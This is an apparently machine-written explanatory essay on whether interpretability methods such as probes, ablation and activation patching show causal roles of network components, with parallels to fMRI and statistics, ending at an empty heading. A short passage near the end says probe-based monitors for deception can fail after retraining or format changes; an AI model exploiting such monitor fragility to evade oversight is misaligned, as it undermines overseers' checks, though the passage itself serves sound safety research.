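# Correlation and Causation in Mapping Neural Network Components to Tasks

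## Network components, tasks and causes: the basic ideas

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. It learns the settings for those calculations from examples. Interpretability is the field that studies what happens between input and output. Many of its results map parts of a network to tasks, much as a brain atlas maps areas to vision, movement or speech. Brain researchers have made such maps for far longer, and they still disagree about what it means to assign an area to a task.

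### What "these units do arithmetic" could mean

The claim that certain units of a language model, the smallest working parts of the network, do arithmetic could mean several things. The units could be active while the model works on sums, or an observer could be able to read the answer from their activity. The model could fail at arithmetic without them. Or they could compute a particular step of the sum that somebody could write down. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a unit that responds to any digit will be active during arithmetic, but it will be just as active for telephone numbers.

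Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gathered several of these kinds of evidence on three Llama-3 language models. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activity, to predict the answer from the model's internal state just before it replies. In the largest model, the probe passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29, with 92% for problems in symbols, 97% for Python code and 93% for word problems. The answer can therefore be read from the model's internal state, whether or not the model uses it in that form. When they disabled the units that mattered in all three formats, the model's support for the correct answer dropped quickly, while disabling equally many random units had little effect. Finally, they labelled each unit according to the inputs that excited it most, for example "the result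 lies in a certain range" or "the result leaves a certain remainder". Only these labels concern the steps of the calculation, and they rest on association alone. On average, 31% of the units received the same label in all three formats, though the sets of labels overlapped considerably more.

A claim about a specific step in a model's computation can be tested more directly. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that separate groups of units produce the ones, tens and hundreds digits of a result. To test this, one can run the model on 123 + 456, which makes 579, but replace the activity of the supposed hundreds group with its activity from a run on 123 + 562, which makes 685. If the proposal is right, the model should now favour 679, because only the hundreds digit should change.

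### Units, layers and tasks

A network computes in layers. In slightly simplified notation from *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the input is a₀ = x, each later layer is computed from the one before it, aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), and the last layer is the output y. Each aₖ is a list of numbers. A unit is one place in the list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. The parameters are the numbers inside the functions fₖ, mostly connection strengths. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a parameter, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

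Studies often focus on something other than a single unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses whole layers, groups of units, attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another) and directions, which are weighted mixtures of many units' activations. "Component" covers all of these, as well as sets of parameters. A researcher can examine units one by one, but needs an additional tool, such as a trained classifier, to find a direction.

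A task is a set of inputs with correct outputs, and results can depend on which inputs are included. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of a set of 2,520 multiplications when Naganna and colleagues posed them in code, 75% in symbols and 65% as word problems. Anyone who claims that a component belongs to multiplication therefore needs to specify which of these formats they mean. The researchers also kept only problems that the model answered correctly, so the units they found belong, strictly speaking, to successful arithmetic.

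It also helps to distinguish a system's performance from its procedure and its parts. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) takes this division from the vision scientist David Marr and illustrates it with grammar. A claim about performance would be that a model completes sentences correctly. A claim about procedure would be that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then matches the verb. A claim about parts would be that a certain set of units encodes the subject's number. A map of components to tasks connects parts with performance and can leave out the procedure altogether.

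### How brain imaging assigns tasks to areas

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in use since the early 1990s, is the main tool for making such maps in humans. It detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Working neurons draw more oxygen from nearby vessels, but they also release substances that widen those vessels, and the extra inflow normally more than replaces the oxygen they use (Turner, 2016, *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*). The blood in an active region therefore becomes richer in oxygen, which changes its magnetic properties, and the scanner detects this change.

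To connect the signal with a task, researchers compare two conditions. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) had 40 volunteers continue number series in the scanner. For example, the number after 33, 38 and 48 is 63, because the steps grow from 5 to 10 to 15. In the control condition, the volunteers saw a row of letters and pressed a button to indicate whether the first was a vowel. Both conditions involve looking at a screen and pressing buttons, so subtracting the signal during the letter task from the signal during the number task should leave only the signal related to calculation.

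The method goes back to Franciscus Donders in the nineteenth century. He compared simple reaction times with reaction times in tasks that required a choice, and took the difference as the time needed to choose (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, *Donders is dead*, 2015). The method assumes "pure insertion", meaning that one can add a mental process to a task without changing the rest of the task. Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), considers this assumption often untenable for mental processes and bound to fail at the level of neurons, because most brain processes are highly nonlinear. Additional control conditions help somewhat. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related technique, recommends using a variety of them to increase confidence that a region is specific to the process of interest.

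Even a clean subtraction of one condition from another compares only blood signals. Epp and colleagues estimated oxygen consumption separately and found that it changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels (the small blocks of tissue that make up a scan) where the signal changed significantly. When they compared arithmetic with letters, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell.

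In these experiments, the researcher changes the task and observes the brain area, so the subtraction can show that the task affects the area. It cannot show whether the area affects performance, even with better scanners, because nobody has changed the area.

### Causes and interventions

Interpretability has largely borrowed its notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets it out, X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would change Y. The standard illustration is a barometer. A low reading predicts a storm, because low air pressure produces both, but nobody brings on a storm by moving the needle. Pearl's notation keeps the two situations apart. Observing a low reading raises the probability of a storm:

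P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

Setting the reading from outside, written with the operator "do", leaves it where it was:

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

For Woodward, a manipulation of X counts as an intervention only if it alone determines the value of X, can affect Y only through X, is not caused by anything that affects Y by another route, and leaves Y's other causes unchanged. Giving patients a pill with a placebo effect violates the second condition, because it speeds recovery even if the compound does nothing.

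Critics call the definition circular because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Defenders accept that the definition cannot reduce causation to something simpler. They reply that people can recognise an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y, so they can still use an experiment to find out.

Pearl's formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies how its direct causes determine it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose that Y = X + U and Z = X + Y + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 2X + W, with W = U + V. Both versions imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z, so observing the system for longer will not show which is right. But forcing Y up by one raises Z by one under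 the original equation and leaves Z unchanged under the rewritten one.

### A network as a structural causal model

A trained network fits this scheme unusually well. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the correspondence. A structural causal model contains exogenous variables, which come from outside, endogenous variables, which follow from the exogenous ones through fixed functions, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. In a network, the input is exogenous, the activations and output are endogenous, and the layers' calculations are the functions. The distribution is whatever collection of inputs the researcher draws from. The model must include it because correlations exist only across a range of inputs, and another range may produce different ones. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) had already treated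 networks this way to compute the average causal effect of each input feature on the output. The model describes the network's own calculation and, as McGrath and colleagues point out, doesn't imply that the network has learnt what causes what in the world.

In most sciences, experiments are used to find unknown equations, but anyone who has a network's parameters already has its equations. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on a single unit therefore reveals a causal link to every unit downstream of it, which merely reproduces the wiring. A unit will almost certainly have some effect on the output. The open questions are how large that effect is for the inputs of a given task, and whether any short description of the task captures it.

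### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Suppose a unit seems to track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Let A be the unit's activation and Y be the model's choice between "writes" and "write" after a subject such as "The authors".

At the level of association, the question is whether A and Y go together across many sentences, that is, whether P(Y | A) differs from P(Y). They may well go together because the word "authors" influences both the unit and, by a separate route, the verb. The unit would then predict the verb without affecting it, as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

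At the level of intervention, we set A to a value typical of plural subjects and compare P(Y | do(A = a)) with P(Y). If the two distributions differ, changing the unit changes the verb, on average, for the sentences tested.

A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, after the model has written "The authors writes", we can ask whether it would have written "write" if A had been higher and everything else the same. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, replace the equation for A, and recalculate the outcome.

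Joshi and colleagues insist that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. In a pilot study, they reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure depends on where they placed ordinary verbs such as "encodes" on Pearl's scale, and they attribute it more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

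They also regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for a single activation in a deterministic network, because the researcher knows the input and background conditions, and can overwrite the activation and run the same sentence again. *The Tangled Web They Weave* offers another method, which is to change the input and let the unchanged network compute the rest. Claims about a concept, such as plurality, are harder to verify, because the researcher has to decide which activations make up the concept and what stays fixed while it changes.

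On this scale, units being active during arithmetic and a probe being able to read the answer are both associations, while the network failing after the units are removed is the result of an intervention. The claim that the units compute a specific step implies a particular result for each of many interventions, as in the hundreds-digit example.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Its counterpart in brain research is the lesion. In both fields, inferring what a part does from the effects of damaging it is less reliable than it seems.

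Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the output moves towards the one that belongs to the first input, the component carried something that made the difference. Mueller and colleagues give the usual measure of the effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the component's normal activation, and z₂ is the substitute activation. If the model gives "write" a probability of 0.9 after "The authors", but 0.3 when the unit's activation is replaced with its activation on "The author", the unit's indirect effect is 0.6.

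Naganna and colleagues used patching to correct a model's mistakes. They took problems that the model solved in code or in words but got wrong in symbols, and copied the activations of about 50 shared units per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the wrong multiplications. Copying the same number of random units corrected almost none. The result is strong evidence that the shared units carry the information the output needs, but weaker evidence that they compute it, because the successful run had the same operands and the activations copied from its late layers may already have contained the answer.

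### What researchers can reach in a network and in a brain

With access to a network's parameters, a researcher can record every activation, change any of them and run the same input again with everything else identical. Nothing comparable is possible in human brains. An fMRI scan typically has voxels about 3 mm across, and researchers commonly blur the image to 8 or 10 mm. Turner estimates that a 0.3 mm voxel contains no more than a few thousand pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A 3 mm voxel has a thousand times the volume, so it may hold a few million. Researchers also cannot tell from the signal whether a region's output is excitatory or inhibitory. According to Logothetis, the signal can even rise when excitation and inhibition increase in balance, without a net increase in the region's output.

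Changing the human brain is harder than recording from it. Much of what we know about losing part of the brain comes from strokes, injuries and operations, where nobody chose the site to answer a scientific question and the damage rarely stops at the border of an area. Researchers cannot restore the tissue and test the patient again. Logothetis recommends combining fMRI with other techniques and with animal studies, where researchers can record from and stimulate neurons directly.

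Even with full access, a network is hard to understand, because just twenty units have more than a million possible subsets. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, points to results showing that, in the worst case, a complete account of a circuit needs a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units. Researchers take shortcuts even when they test units one at a time. Naganna and colleagues first estimated each unit's effect from a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the activation, and then patched only the 2,000 most promising units in each layer.

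## What an association between a component and a task implies about causes

Most maps of components to tasks start from recorded activity, because recording takes less work than intervening. Recordings yield associations, and an association usually has several possible causal explanations. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which of these explanations a given analysis can rule out. The rules are for brain data, but the same reasoning applies to artificial networks.

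### Chains, forks and colliders

The rules build on three small diagrams in which an arrow means "causes".

In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C only through B. For example, a switch turns on a heater, which warms a room. The switch's position predicts the room's temperature, but it gives no further information about the temperature to someone who already knows whether the heater is on.

In a fork, A ← B → C, B causes both A and C. For example, air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings the storm. Among days with the same air pressure, the needle no longer helps to predict the storm. Chains and forks produce the same pattern in the data, so we can't tell them apart by observation alone.

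A collider, A → B ← C, produces the opposite pattern. Suppose fires and burnt toast are independent, and either one sets off a smoke alarm. Once the alarm is ringing, learning that somebody burnt the toast makes a fire less likely.

Inferring arrows from such patterns requires two assumptions. The causal Markov condition is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the data are those the arrows imply. This rules out, for example, two influences that cancel exactly.

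### Encoding and decoding models

An encoding model predicts activity from the experimental condition, and a decoding model predicts the condition from activity. They also judge the importance of a single feature, such as a voxel or a unit, by different tests. With C for the condition and X for the whole list of features X₁, X₂ and so on, a feature Xᵢ is relevant to the encoding model if its activity varies with the condition:

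P(Xᵢ | C) ≠ P(Xᵢ)

It is relevant to the decoding model if it improves the prediction when all the other features are already available:

P(C | X) ≠ P(C | X without Xᵢ)

Weichwald and colleagues also distinguish between stimulus-based and response-based experiments. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition is a stimulus, such as a picture, which researchers can randomize and present before measuring the activity. In a response-based experiment, the condition is something the subject does afterwards, such as moving the left or right hand, which researchers cannot randomize.

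| Experiment | Model | If a feature is relevant | If a feature is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-based | Encoding | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect of the stimulus |
| Stimulus-based | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Response-based | Encoding | It causes the response or shares a cause with it | It does not cause the response |
| Response-based | Decoding | No conclusion | No conclusion |

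Only a stimulus-based encoding model gives an unambiguous causal answer whether or not it finds an association. When two things are associated, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Randomizing the stimulus rules out every explanation except that the stimulus causes the activity. When the task variable is a response, such as a hand movement, it cannot have caused activity that came before it, but a hidden common cause remains possible. Alertness, for instance, might both raise activity in a brain area and speed up the hand.

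Decoding models can miss true effects of a stimulus and pick out false ones. If the stimulus affects X₂ only through X₁, a decoder that already uses X₁ gains nothing from X₂, so it can miss that effect. False effects can appear when X₁ is a collider, meaning that the stimulus and another component, X₃, both affect it. A decoder that uses X₁ can then predict the stimulus better by also using X₃, even though the stimulus doesn't affect X₃.

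### A collider in numbers

Suppose that the stimulus S is 0 or 1, equally often, and that background activity N takes each whole number from 0 to 9 equally often, whatever the stimulus. One feature picks up both and the other picks up only the background:

X₁ = S + N

X₂ = N

A reading of X₁ = 5 could mean S = 0 with N = 5, or S = 1 with N = 4. Only the readings 0 and 10 determine S, and they occur on one trial in ten, so the best guess from X₁ alone is right 55% of the time. The best guess from X₂ alone is right 50% of the time. Together they give the stimulus exactly, because S = X₁ − X₂. A linear decoder will therefore assign them the weights +1 and −1. X₂ receives as much weight as X₁, though changing the stimulus would not change X₂, because X₂ measures the noise that the decoder subtracts from X₁. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context".

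Haufe and colleagues had already shown that the weights of a linear decoder do not reliably indicate where the signal is. They had also found that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features turns the decoder into an encoding model. In the example, N has a variance of 8.25 and S a variance of 0.25, so the result is 8.5 − 8.25 = 0.25 for X₁ and 8.25 − 8.25 = 0 for X₂, which correctly places the signal in X₁ alone.

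### Combining the two models

Fitting both an encoding and a decoding model to the same data supports more causal conclusions than fitting either alone. In a stimulus-based experiment, a feature that matters only for encoding is an indirect effect of the stimulus, which acts on it through other measured features. A feature that matters only for decoding provides context. A feature that matters for both is an effect of the stimulus, but may be direct or indirect.

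Weichwald and colleagues tried this on electrical recordings from the scalps of 17 men instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They separated the recordings into six sources and measured the strength of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in each. All six varied with the instruction, so the instruction affected all six. Only two, in sensorimotor and visual cortex, improved decoding when the decoder already had the other five. Hence the instruction affected the other four sources indirectly, and at least one of the sensorimotor and visual sources directly. This inference is weak because the researchers treated a source as irrelevant for decoding when a test found no effect, which doesn't show that there was none. For one of the four sources, the p-value was 0.126, barely above the 0.10 they required to accept independence, so more data could change the conclusion.

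The gain is smaller in response-based experiments. A review quoted by Weichwald and colleagues suggests that the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, strengthens memory by modulating the hippocampus. If amygdala activity predicts memory, but adds nothing to the prediction once hippocampal activity is known, then the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory. It may act through the hippocampus, as the review proposes, but the same data would arise if the hippocampus influenced both the amygdala and memory.

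### The same rules in a network

A researcher who feeds a network randomly chosen inputs and records a unit is running a stimulus-based encoding experiment. If the unit responds more to sums than to other text, the sums caused the response. As with a brain area in a scanner, this result doesn't show whether the unit affects the output. That question falls under the response-based rules, and the unit's activity and the output certainly have a common cause, because the input determines both.

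In brains, the main obstacle to inferring causes from associations is unmeasured activity. Mehler and Kording (2018) argue in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* that a third, unrecorded neuron could produce any association between two recorded ones, and that unrecorded neurons outnumber recorded ones by many orders of magnitude. They add that terms such as "connectivity" and "information flow" make correlations sound like mechanisms.

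Researchers can record everything in a network, but observation alone is still not enough to establish causes. The usual way to rule out a common cause is to compare cases where it is the same but the suspected cause differs. When the common cause is the input to a deterministic network, no such cases exist, because the same input always produces the same activation. Only an intervention can change a unit's activation while the input stays fixed. The faithfulness assumption is also less likely to hold than in noisy data. If two units always have the same value and both feed the output, neither improves a decoder that already has the other, so the decoding test rejects both even though they are direct causes.

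A unit with no outgoing connections makes the problem plain. Suppose that a network chooses between "write" and "writes", and that two of its units, u and v, both equal 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. The network computes

score = 4v + 0u − 2

and answers "write" if the score is positive. A probe on u is right every time. Ablating u changes nothing, because the network multiplies it by zero. Setting v to zero makes the network treat every subject as singular. Since u and v have identical recordings, no analysis of those recordings, however sophisticated, could show which one matters.

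Conversely, a nearly silent unit can matter a great deal. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They then removed its units in many combinations to calculate each one's average contribution. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large. A unit's contribution depends on its activity and on what the rest of the network does with that activity, but recordings of the unit capture only the activity itself.

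### Do networks use what a probe can read?

Around 2020, researchers in language processing began testing whether real networks hold much information that they do not use. Probes for grammatical properties were common by then. Researchers kept them simple because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains, a complex probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Many also compared their results with those from probes on random networks, but neither precaution shows that the network uses the information.

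Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present, where chance accuracy was 50%. For one type of network, the probe reached 82.8% after the control training and 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. Networks evidently retain information that their task does not require. The experiment does not show whether this information influences the networks' answers, because the researchers did not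 test the networks with it removed.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about properties such as part of speech from BERT, an early language model that fills in words from context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. With nothing deleted, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

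| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

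The probes detected phrase boundaries easily, yet deleting this information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it before the layer they edited. Part of speech clearly matters, since deleting it did far more damage than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and losing any 738 would severely damage performance. The study also reports no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but it tested only six properties, too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

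More recent studies have found mismatches in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined a network that counts objects in pictures. The network divides each picture into patches and gathers the evidence in a separate summary position, which it uses to produce its answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations had no effect. By that stage, apparently no further information passes from the patches to the summary position, so they resemble the unit with no outgoing connections. In the middle layers, the same patches predicted the count poorly, but copying the activations of one such patch from a picture with two objects into a run on a picture with one object made the network answer "two".

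This second result is consistent with the rule that a feature irrelevant for encoding cannot be a cause, because a weak linear probe result is not evidence of independence. The information may be faint, or present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task whose solution they knew. Their small networks completed strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. A probe's estimates of how many brackets were open had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, but deleting the directions the probe used did not lower the network's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. However, further interventions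 indicated that information about how many brackets are open helps direct that attention, so it is safer to conclude that the network can do without this information than that it does not use it.

Large language models can encode the correct answer when they output a wrong one. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

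### Why readable information can have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation in terms of steering, which means pushing a network's activations along a direction to change its output. Let v be a small push. Let J be the matrix that converts a change in activations into changes in the model's scores for each possible next word, and let r be a list with a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The change in the total probability of the concept's words is then approximately

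σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where σ is the standard deviation and corr the correlation, both taken over the vocabulary with each word weighted by its current probability. The first factor is large if the push has much effect on the output. The second is small if the concept's words are all but impossible in the context, or already all but certain. The third is positive if the push favours the concept's words over others, and negative if it suppresses them.

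Training a probe doesn't maximize any of these factors. In the four models that Shafran and Geva tested, the output was sensitive to only about 1% of the available dimensions, and the probes' directions moved it only 38% more than random directions did. Confining the probes to the sensitive dimensions improved steering by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and made the probes only 3% less accurate at detecting the concept. Two probes can thus be almost equally accurate but differ widely in their effects. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two methods sorted a medical model's failures into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), using directions that had little in common.

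A single probe can also combine directions that affect the output with others that hardly do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and split its direction into many simpler features. Removing features that influenced both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mainly influenced the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The first group was also expected to have a larger effect, because its features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer.

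How information is stored matters as well as whether it is there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares a flexible trained probe with the model's own output layer, applying both to the activations of intermediate layers. For questions about geography, the probe was always right at the best layer, but the output layer recovered only 28% of the answers. The output layer's results tracked the model's accuracy, which makes them a better guide than the probe's to what the model is about to do, though the relationship is still an association.

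### Comparing patterns of activity between systems

Researchers also use associations to argue that a network works like a brain. In representational similarity analysis, they measure how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli, collect the differences in a table, and correlate the tables of two systems. A high correlation means that the systems treat the same stimuli as alike, but it doesn't show whether the systems use this information in the same way.

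One reason is that the method ignores rotations and reflections of the activity. Suppose a unit in one system responds to two pictures with 3 and 5, and its counterpart in another system responds with −3 and −5. The responses differ by 2 in both systems, so the tables match. But if the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, as in many networks, only the first system still distinguishes the pictures.

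Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, make this criticism and extend it to encoding models. They fitted two of these models to one person's brain responses in the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things. Both models used the same layer of the same image-recognition network but had different statistical constraints, and they predicted new responses about equally well. The researchers then ablated the 1% of the layer's units that each model weighted most heavily, and measured the damage to the network's recognition of 1,000 kinds of object. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. This result comes from one region in one person, but it shows that models can predict responses equally well while implying that very different units matter.

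Finding similar activations in two language models also does not show that one model's activations will have an effect in the other. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three pairs of models had detectably similar activations, but transplanting activations from one model into the other affected the generated text in only one pair.

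### Decodable but irrelevant information in the brain

Researchers can also use activity in the fusiform face area to tell whether someone is looking at a house or a chair. To test whether this information affects how people see those objects, Schalk and colleagues stimulated the area in a patient who had electrodes in place for medical reasons. He saw an illusory face on top of whatever he was looking at, but the object itself looked the same. Although researchers can decode information about objects from this area, that information seemed to play no part in how he saw them.

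Even if a brain site responds selectively to faces, stimulating it may not change how a person sees them. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with three face-selective sites under the electrodes. Stimulating one made faces appear distorted, but stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, did not.

*Non-necessary neural activity in the primate cortex*, by Tremblay, Testard and colleagues, reports widespread task-related information in brain areas that monkeys did not need for the task. These findings match those from neural networks but are harder to interpret. Stimulation in one or two patients covers few sites and few kinds of behaviour, and an area that an animal can do without may still contribute when it is intact.

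### What associations are good for

One argument for associational work is that it takes less computation than ablation. Researchers can record every unit in a single run of a network, whereas ablating 100,000 units one by one takes 100,000 further runs for each input. In studies of people, recording brain activity is often the only option.

Researchers also use associations to choose where to intervene. Amnesic probing, for example, uses a probe to find the directions to delete. Better observational evidence yields better candidates. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how active they were as well as by their weight in the probe, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they used weight alone.

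Some uses of an association don't require it to be causal. A barometer is useful to a sailor who only wants to know whether a storm is coming, and a probe that detects deception can be useful whether or not the model relies on the direction the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues, who otherwise call for causal evidence, accept that a probe for refusals supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. They object only when researchers also claim that the layer computes refusal. They also discuss a "pragmatic" school of interpretability, which judges methods by measurable success on practical tasks rather than by whether they explain the model.

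This defence holds as long as the association does. A monitor may rely on a by-product of the behaviour or on the format of the test questions, and then fail when either changes. If the model does not use the information the monitor reads, further training could also erase that information without changing the behaviour. Users therefore need to retest a monitor on new kinds of input and after every model update.

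## Findings produced by chance or by untrained networks

An association between a component and a task can also arise by chance. Thousands of comparisons will produce some associations in pure noise, and some interpretability methods give convincing results even on untrained networks. Brain researchers encountered the problem of noise first, and its best-known demonstration is a brain scan of a dead fish.

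### The dead salmon

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes an experiment, first presented in 2009, in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues placed a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, testing each voxel separately. They counted a difference as significant at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large in fewer than one test in a thousand. By this standard, the salmon had a cluster of active voxels in its brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

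Even at this seemingly strict threshold, around 130 of the roughly 130,000 voxels in a typical scan should pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient settings. They were criticizing a habit of analysis, not fMRI itself. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the goal was to win over the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics. That minority was large, as only 60% to 75% of fMRI papers in the five journals the team checked for 2008 used a correction. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 presenters did.

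### How many false hits to expect

Suppose that a researcher checks each of the 768 units in a layer of BERT for a correlation with some task, and accepts any unit with p < 0.05. If no unit has anything to do with the task, the expected number of hits is still

768 × 0.05 = 38.4

A list of 38 "task units" would therefore be no evidence of anything.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a unit would need p < 0.05/768, or about 0.000065, and the chance of even one false hit would stay below 5%. The price is that many real effects fail as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more forgiving, because it limits only the expected share of false hits among all the hits. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k that satisfies

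p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/768

and accepts the first k units. To accept 100 units, for example, the hundredth smallest p-value must be at most 0.0065.

Neighbouring voxels tend to respond similarly, as do many units in the same layer, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test accounts for these similarities. The researcher shuffles the task labels many times, repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle and records the strongest effect. A real effect should be stronger than nearly all of those recorded.

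### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests does not make the size of an effect trustworthy. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from correlations that seemed too good to be true, such as one of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in a small brain region. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation that a study can expect to observe:

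observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" estimates the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7. Even a perfect relationship between personality and brain activity should therefore produce a measured correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 such articles how they had calculated their results, and got answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had first picked out the voxels that correlated with the trait, and had then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. To show why this inflates the correlation, Vul and colleagues generated random numbers for 10 imaginary people with 10,000 voxels each, and kept the voxels that correlated with an equally random trait at p < 0.01.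 With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to pass that threshold, so every voxel they kept correlated strongly with the trait by chance. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

The remedy is to choose the voxels using one half of the data and measure the effect on the other half. Splitting the data also matters in neural networks, where it removed much of the apparent advantage of the features Tiwari and colleagues had selected from a truth probe.

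### Failed corrections and disagreeing analysts

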